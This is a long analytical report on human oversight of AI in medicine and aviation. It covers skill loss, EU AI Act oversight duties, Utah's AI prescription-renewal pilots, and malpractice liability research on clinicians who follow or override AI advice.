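Aviation regulators already recommend manual practice. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and EASA gave similar advice that year. But in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no good way of knowing how often airline pilots actually flew by hand. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings. No trial seems to have shown how much practice is enough.

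The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount. If a pilot disconnects the autopilot but leaves the map and steering cues on, she mainly practises hand-flying, the skill that held up best in the study by Casner and colleagues. To practise the thinking, she would have to turn off the map and cues too, in a simulator or in quiet conditions with the other pilot monitoring.

A radiologist could get the equivalent practice by reading a share of scans before seeing the software's marks. If she then checks the marks before her final decision, the patient still benefits from the software. Her first answers would also show whether her unaided accuracy was declining. This is harder to arrange for colonoscopy because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice. The Polish doctors had far more unassisted practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still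 fell. If the cause was inattention, reminding doctors to search the whole image might help more than extra practice.

Simulated failures address inattention more directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had been given wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough. The failures used in training also have to be hard to predict. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams found that airline pilots handled emergencies very well when they were presented as in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise.

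Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could similarly test clinicians on old scans with known diagnoses, including some that the AI got wrong, without putting a patient at risk.

The obvious precaution for trainees is to have them complete some cases without AI before they qualify. Nobody has established how many such cases trainees need, or whether these should come before the cases with AI or alongside them. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians perform without AI, but says the idea needs testing first. An audit at the end of training would at least identify trainees who can find adenomas only with the software on.

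EASA wants developers to consider skill loss before approval. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the "risk of de-skilling" among the agency's proposed ethics-based assessments. Under the 2024 Concept Paper, an applicant would assess that risk and reduce it through training. But skill loss may take years to appear, so applicants can only predict it when they apply. The assessment would be more useful if airlines had to test pilots' unaided reasoning regularly after approval and report the results.

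### A study that could measure the loss

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. This design would suit a temporary loss of skill. If the loss lasts, doctors who start with AI will carry it into their period without AI, and the trial will understate the difference between the two periods.

A better study of lasting effects would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for two years or more. Researchers would measure every doctor's unaided detection rate before the trial, every few months during it, and again after removing the software. They would also record inspection times and patients' reasons for coming. Both groups would work through the same seasons, policy changes and waiting lists, so these could not easily explain a fall in only one group's detection rate. Some of the doctors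 should be trainees, analysed separately because they may gain skill while experienced colleagues lose it.

All the doctors should also review the same recorded colonoscopies, including some in which the software's marks are wrong or missing. This would directly measure how often they correct the AI's errors, which their detection rate without AI doesn't.

Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, if every result were independent. But results from the same doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor did 100 colonoscopies and the results had a modest correlation of 0.02 within each doctor, the trial would need about 10,000 colonoscopies by 100 doctors in each group, though measuring each doctor beforehand would reduce that number. The Polish study had 19 doctors and the Norwegian trial had 13.

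## Rules that require a human to decide

A clinician can use her diagnostic skill to correct a program only if her employer and the law let her overrule it. Lawmakers, aviation authorities and professional bodies have written rules to protect that power. Some require a person to make each decision, while others require only that a person be able to step in.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The developer must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

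- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such systems. A hospital, for example, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

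Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A hospital could in principle comply while letting a system act first, as long as a clinician can stop it and reverse what it did.

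Under the 2026 Omnibus, these duties will apply to uses the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. Aircraft systems will come under EASA's specifications instead.

### Final authority in the cockpit

Aviation had rules about who decides long before AI. International rules give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". US rules also make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and let her break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. She doesn't need permission first, but the FAA may ask for a written report afterwards.

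A pilot has authority over the whole flight, but she doesn't have to approve every automatic action, such as the autopilot's constant adjustments to the controls. She must normally follow a resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system.

Pilots' organisations want to keep this arrangement as AI is introduced. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports on a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). The two organisations argue that anyone accountable for the outcome of a flight must understand its systems and have matching control over them. They want AI to offer options instead of directives, and pilots to be able to override it at all times.

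The principle is fair, but the demands go further than existing practice. TCAS gives directives, and it would be less safe if it gave options. Airbus's flight-control computers normally limit how steeply a pilot can bank the aircraft, however hard she pushes the stick. Pilots accept these limits on their control because engineers have tested the systems thoroughly and airlines train crews to use them. The pilots' proposal suits a diversion aid better, since the crew have time to compare airports and may have information that the aid lacks.

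### Reserving medical decisions for clinicians

The World Health Organization says in its guidance on AI, which Gitau quotes, that "the final decision should remain with humans". Medical regulators mostly reach the same result by applying existing duties. Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI, and the US Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024. Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, tells practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output. These statements establish who is responsible for a decision but give little guidance on how much checking is enough.

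California has a more specific law for health insurers. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a treatment enough for the insurer to cover it. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

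A signature alone doesn't show that anyone considered those things. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna said the system used no AI and existed to speed up payment. But a rule that required only a doctor's name on each denial would have allowed this. California's requirement to consider the individual patient is stronger, provided someone checks how insurers apply it.

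The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted policies on AI in clinical and insurance decisions in June 2026. The policies, described in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, say AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The association opposes even "semiautonomous" AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each denial, and it wants audits every year and whenever a model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change significantly. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping these decisions, as pilots do in theirs, but audits would produce evidence that others could check.

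More rules may follow. RSM's *Health care industry trend watch* (2026) cites the AMA's count of 250 health AI bills introduced in 34 states during the year, some of them on human review. In Congress, a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell would let people affected by an AI-assisted decision get a timely review by a qualified person (Crowell & Moring, *Proposed AI Governance Framework*, 2026).

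### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

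Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would have a chance to review both the justification and the evidence.

The experiments described earlier support the first half of his argument. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating AI output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The FDA's exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether they catch errors. The claim about legitimising flawed systems is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check.

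Reviewers who miss too many errors may still stop some. The Kenyan clinicians stopped up to 48 harmful recommendations that would have reached patients if the clinic had removed the clinicians' power to refuse. Green's argument is therefore a better reason to demand evidence about oversight than to abolish oversight.

### Eleven minutes with the feverish child

Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when organisations assign it to people who can't carry it out. The four conditions mentioned at the start are knowledge, time to think, authority and a real chance to intervene. Sebin and Karaman Sebin take them from work by van de Sande and colleagues.

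Suppose the clinician treating the feverish child has eleven minutes for each patient. If the history, examination and notes take nine, she has two left for the program's advice. She can check the child's weight in seconds, but counting breaths properly takes a full minute. A rapid malaria test usually takes at least 15 minutes, longer than the whole visit, so she can use it only if the clinic lets the child wait while she sees someone else. Her chance to intervene therefore depends partly on how the clinic schedules patients.

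In 330 minutes, the clinician can see 30 patients at eleven minutes each, but only 23 if she spends three more minutes on an extra check at every visit. Under the protocol described earlier, she would make the extra check only when her diagnosis differed from the program's, which happened in 19% of visits. That would add about 17 minutes to a 30-patient day.

She knows what pneumonia looks like in a two-year-old, but she can't know how often the program is wrong about two-year-olds unless the developer or the clinic has measured it. She also has the formal authority to reject the advice, but she may hesitate to use it if her manager ranks staff by how many alerts they leave unresolved, as Penda did.

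The AI Act covers knowledge, authority and the chance to intervene fairly directly. It doesn't mention time, although a court might decide that "necessary support" includes it.

Meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The trained physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, could look things up, and were free to reject the advice. They had no patient to examine, which may have mattered a great deal. Still, a clinic that meets all four conditions should also measure how many errors its staff catch, as Green would require.

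### Utah's definition of a real review

A draft law in Utah tries to describe what an adequate check looks like. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session and has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, for a "meaningful review", a licensed professional would have to judge each patient's own output before the patient receives it, and be free to change or refuse it. Five things would not count:

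- looking at only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure only that the software worked or the paperwork is in order
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or short of the information she needs

The last item covers the eleven-minute problem, though someone would still have to set the minimum review time. Hospitals could start by recording how long reviews take and how often clinicians override the advice, both of which Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest monitoring. The recorded times would make it easy to identify a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each case.

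The draft would also bar hospitals from requiring clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of employment, which would strengthen clinicians' authority to refuse. A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

### Renewing prescriptions with less human approval

Utah already has several such agreements. The best known is with Doctronic, whose AI service has handled prescription renewals in the state since January 2026. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers questions about her health and pays $4. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived legal requirements that would have prevented the service, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

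The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the AI to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled drugs. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

The plan is to reduce physicians' involvement in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians would review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI would call a clinician only when its own rules required it. Other accounts differ. Healthesystems puts the first stage at 250 patients in total, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that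 physicians will check 10% of cases in the second stage and a random sample in the third.

The difference matters because 250 renewals spread over 190 medicines would average little more than one per medicine. Even if all 250 were for similar medicines and none was unsafe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit.

In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal that Doctronic's AI recommended in Utah, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), although the state has often attracted attention for autonomous prescribing. The pilot program therefore can't yet show what happens when nobody approves individual cases.

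### What the physicians' reviews have found

Fierce Healthcare reported the company's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% agreement rate is generous. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered.

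If the second physicians were right, the first reviews correctly delayed about three of every 100 recommended renewals and needlessly delayed about six. By the earlier calculation, the check made decisions less accurate overall. But a needless question usually only makes the patient wait, so the check was still worthwhile if an unsound renewal does more than twice as much harm as that wait.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help some patients get their medicines sooner, but the company would need to check that the system did not also approve more unsafe ones.

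The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that they had flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI each time. Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. If the 13 were among those, at least 2% of completed renewals raised a concern that two physicians shared. This doesn't mean that 2% of patients were harmed. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious incidents but lacked robust evidence of benefits.

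In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot programme. Utah kept it running, removed two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that renewing a prescription often requires individual judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or missed a blood test.

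Missing blood tests are an especially difficult problem. Thyroid medicine, for example, can't be used safely without them. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. In August, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that public materials did not show that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If an AI never receives an abnormal result, it can't refer the patient to a doctor because of it, and a physician who sees only the same information can't catch the problem either unless she asks for the result.

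A doctor who knows the patient would do better than an AI prescriber, but some patients don't have such a doctor. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* argues that India should compare AI prescribing with the care people actually get, which often means buying medicines without a prescription. For some patients in Utah, the fair comparison may be with running out of their blood-pressure tablets.

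### The newer pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilot programs. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will prescribe for mild to moderate acne. In the first stage of each program, licensed professionals review the output before it is used.

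Nolla's AI can prescribe medicines that are new to the patient, but only to adults, and only eight creams and other topical treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterward. A physician will then check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. According to Hindustan Times, regulators must separately approve each move to lighter review. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

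If Nolla issued 500 prescriptions in a month and five were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. That may be acceptable for a cream whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but would be a poor safeguard for a heart medicine.

Under Utah's own draft law, neither the weekly batches nor the monthly sample would count as meaningful review. Each Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. In the last stage, up to nine in ten patients could receive a prescription that no clinician has read.

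## Who is liable when advice is followed or overridden

If a cream prescribed in Utah's acne pilot injures a patient, she may want to sue the clinician whose name is on the prescription, the clinic or the company that built the AI. A doctor who reads every recommendation can face a lawsuit too, whether she follows or rejects the advice. Because courts have decided very few such cases, lawyers reason from older rules about careless professionals and faulty products, and researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

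### What a patient has to prove

Most claims against doctors are for negligence, and the patient has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, as she does to anyone she treats.
2. Breach: she fell short of the standard of care, which is the conduct that negligence law expects of a reasonably competent professional.
3. Causation: her failure probably caused the injury, which usually means a likelihood above 50%.
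4. Harm: the patient suffered a real injury.

Suppose an AI program recommends ten times the right dose of an antibiotic for a feverish child, and the clinician prescribes it. If the pharmacist spots the mistake, the child isn't harmed and so has no claim, however careless the clinician was. If the child takes the drug and suffers kidney damage, the clinician will probably be found liable, because a competent clinician would notice a tenfold overdose whatever its source.

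Liability is harder to judge when a doctor follows an AI's plausible but wrong diagnosis. Expert witnesses tell the court what competent clinicians do, but the profession has no settled practice on how thoroughly to check an AI's advice. Many US states also protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of her colleagues accept. English courts apply a similar rule, provided the practice has a logical basis.

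Causation may be harder to prove than it first appears. Suppose the clinician accepts the program's wrong diagnosis without examining the child. The family has to show that an examination would probably have led her to the right one. If competent clinicians who do examine such children still accept the program's mistake 60% of the time, her lawyer can argue that her carelessness made no difference. That argument isn't far-fetched, since even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Some US states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery instead, which would weaken the lawyer's argument.

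The family could also sue the clinician's employer, which is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient who reasonably believed the doctor was an employee can sometimes still sue the hospital. A hospital can also be negligent itself. Courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise. A lawyer could argue that the same duty covers software, and that a hospital breached it by skipping local validation.

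### One chemotherapy dose, eight outcomes

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) analyzed how these rules apply to AI advice in the United States, sorting cases by whether the advice matched the standard of care, whether it was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has ovarian cancer. The standard dose of her drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and the hospital's AI recommends either that dose or 4,500 mg. For simplicity, we assume that one of these doses is right for her and the other will injure her.

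| AI recommends | Right dose for her | Doctor gives | Injury | Doctor probably liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | No | No |
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Yes | No |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | No | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | No | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Yes | No |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Yes | Yes |
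| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | No | No |

Whatever the AI recommends, the doctor is probably liable if she gives 4,500 mg and it injures the patient, but not otherwise.

The law punishes over-reliance on nonstandard AI advice but tolerates under-reliance, which gives doctors a reason to reject unusual advice even when it is good. Suppose the AI recommends 4,500 mg for 100 patients instead of the standard 900 mg, and is right for 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it injures 10 patients and could face 10 strong claims. A doctor who always gives 900 mg injures 90 patients and would probably win every case.

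Two rows could change as AI becomes more common: the one where the doctor rejects good advice to give 4,500 mg, and the one where she follows bad advice to give it. HealthExec quotes a prediction by Price and colleagues that relying on AI to depart from standard care will become a defence well before courts hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. The respectable-minority rule explains why the defence would come first. Once enough doctors follow the AI, the rule protects a doctor who does the same, but it also protects one who keeps to the old dose.

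Courts can require a precaution before the profession adopts it, though they rarely do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40. A court might one day hold a professional liable for skipping a cheap and accurate AI check that is not yet routine.

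Aviation rules make following a collision-avoidance advisory the standard for pilots, so a pilot who climbs in response to a TCAS advisory to climb has acted competently. No medical body has made following a chemotherapy program's recommendations the standard for doctors.

### Potential jurors disagree with the grid

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor's conduct was reasonable, and they may not reason as legal scholars do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with the same two doses. The researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each person read one story in which the doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether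 a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with laypeople in the United States and Germany, and with German physicians. They included the physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries.

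| Advice, and what the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg advised and given | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| 900 mg advised, 4,500 mg given | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| 4,500 mg advised and given | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| 4,500 mg advised, 900 mg given | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint, 60.07, in the published paper.)

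According to the grid, a doctor who follows bad advice to give 4,500 mg is liable, and one who rejects good advice and gives 900 mg is safe. The Americans in 2020 rated the doctor who gave 4,500 mg slightly more reasonable. In the later samples, neither choice was rated clearly better. All four groups judged a doctor who rejects standard advice and gives something unusual more harshly than one who accepts the advice.

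Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because participants gave doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. They conclude that liability law is unlikely to hold back AI and may even encourage doctors to follow it. Hindsight may explain part of the result, because the patient was always harmed and participants could see that a doctor who rejected the AI had rejected good advice.

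The effect also seems to have shrunk. Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.9 points in 2020 but only 0.7 in 2023. The samples and the wording of the question differed, so the drop may not mean the public has become less impressed by AI, but the older figure is no longer safe for a lawyer to rely on.

The evidence that German physicians also "follow both" is weaker. In that pattern, how harshly a doctor is judged for rejecting advice depends on whether the advice was standard, but this effect was not statistically significant among the 248 physicians. They rated a doctor who followed advice to give five times the usual dose as highly as one who followed advice to give the usual dose. If court-appointed experts think the same way, they may be too forgiving of doctors who accept unusual advice without checking it.

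### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Court cases may more often involve a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged an abnormality. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues studied this situation in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

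For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient was:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. An AI that caught the bleed raised the share of people who sided against her by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, more than when the AI had also missed it.

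Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that this is because people assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it doesn't. This makes sense when the AI raised an alert. In the earlier example of a condition that 2% of patients have, 98 of the 114 alerts were false, so a juror who knew that could understand why a radiologist dismissed one.

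This explains the fall from 50% to 33% less naturally, because there the radiologist and the AI agreed. Participants may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if even a tool whose all-clears are rarely wrong missed it.

Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond to the penalty with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans mainly to protect themselves. A radiologist who ordered a follow-up for every alert in that example would send 98 healthy people per 1,000 for a test they don't need. She would be accepting advice she thinks is wrong because rejecting it is legally risky.

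### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people read the same brain-bleed case. The AI flagged the bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. The others read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it.

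After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The radiologist who looked twice missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Participants still gave her credit for care, which is what they are supposed to judge under negligence law. But trials have not shown that deciding before seeing the AI's advice catches more errors overall, so a hospital that adopted the routine could win more lawsuits without missing fewer bleeds.

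### Why mock verdicts are weak evidence

Participants in these experiments read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony from experts on both sides, receive instructions from a judge, and argue with each other before they vote. The mock jurors also judged only breach. Causation, often the hardest part of a real case, was already settled in the stories.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury because patients drop them, judges dismiss them or the parties settle. The likely verdict still influences the size of a settlement, but so do legal costs and the doctor's wish to avoid publicity.

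Real juries also side with doctors more often than the participants in Bernstein's experiment did. Peters (2009), in *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims*, found that doctors win about half of jury trials even when the evidence of negligence is strong, about 70% when it is borderline, and 80% to 90% when it is weak. In Bernstein's experiment, most participants sided with the patient even when they read nothing about AI. The experiment's percentages are therefore poor predictions of court outcomes, and the differences between its versions are more informative.

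Those differences could be larger or smaller with a real jury. Suppose 12 jurors each form an opinion separately and the jury then adopts the majority view. If each juror has a 50% chance of favouring the patient, at least seven of the 12 will do so in 39% of juries. If each has a 72.9% chance, that rises to 92% of juries. A 23-point gap between individuals would become a 53-point gap between verdicts. But a good expert witness might explain false alarms so well that the gap disappears. Nobody has run these experiments with juries that deliberate after hearing opposing experts on AI.

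### What courts and lawmakers have decided

The clearest US decision, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), concerns the developer of a tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the Alabama Supreme Court found the developer not liable in a wrongful-death claim because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The decision binds only Alabama's courts and depended on one contract. But almost any developer can write a clause that leaves final decisions to a human, and that clause also protects the company if the human misses the tool's mistake.

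Under strict liability, patients injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer without proving negligence, but US courts have often doubted that software counts as a product. Manufacturers of drugs and devices can also usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, on the theory that the doctor will use her own judgement.

England has a similar gap. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. In an early 2026 consultation paper, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, took the view that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI supplied on its own. On that view, a patient harmed by a faulty infusion pump with AI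 inside could claim under the Act, but a patient harmed by the same advice on a web page would have to prove negligence.

The Taskforce sees an advantage in negligence law because a court can examine everyone involved and divide the blame, for example between a hospital that deployed a tool carelessly and a developer that exaggerated its accuracy. Phillips agrees but points out that without decided cases, doctors and hospitals don't know what standard they have to meet. Courts take professional guidance into account, so medical bodies could help by stating what a reasonable doctor does before accepting an AI's advice. The Taskforce planned to publish its final statement in July 2026. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review product liability.

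The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a remote server. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so most clinical tools already in use will stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update substantially changes the tools.

Several of the Directive's provisions matter to a patient who received wrong AI advice:

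- She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused her injury.
- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely.
- The developer can remain liable for faults that its own updates introduce after sale.
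- The developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.
- The developer's liability to her doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as a doctor who failed to catch the error, also contributed.

The last two would make a defence like the one in Alabama much harder to argue. National law may still let the developer recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital.

However, a wrong recommendation doesn't prove that a product is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody expects a diagnostic program to be right every time. If a program misdiagnoses 2% of patients and its developer disclosed this, a misdiagnosed patient may have no claim. She would have a better case if the program misdiagnosed 20% of infants and the developer hadn't said so. Her lawyer could also argue that the developer should foresee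 that busy clinicians will accept advice without checking it, and should design the product accordingly. The Directive covers foreseeable use, but courts have not yet ruled on that argument.

The Directive leaves the doctor's own liability to national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

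### The "liability sink"

Doctors' organisations argue that their members carry risks that other people create. One of them is Medical Protection, a British non-profit that defends doctors and other health professionals against claims. According to Phillips, it warns in a 2026 paper that clinicians who reject good AI advice may be accused of negligence, and that those who follow bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over the system. It wants product liability law to cover AI.

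Doctors in England rarely have to pay negligence claims from their own savings. The National Health Service (NHS) pays for the negligence of its hospital staff, and a state scheme has covered family doctors since 2019. An NHS doctor can still face years of litigation and an investigation by the General Medical Council. Doctors in private practice need their own cover.

American doctors are more exposed to liability. Sara Gerke, who helped devise the grid, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals bear the liability under current law. Her team also held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU, who generally accepted that they were responsible even when they used AI. They did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

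On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities for clinical AI. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from AI harm when they don't control how others build and deploy the AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. A hospital that signs one can end up paying for an error that only the vendor could have prevented.

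Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires a tool, the AMA wants the organisations behind it to be responsible for its errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. As an example, it describes plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, inputs the physician may be unable to verify.

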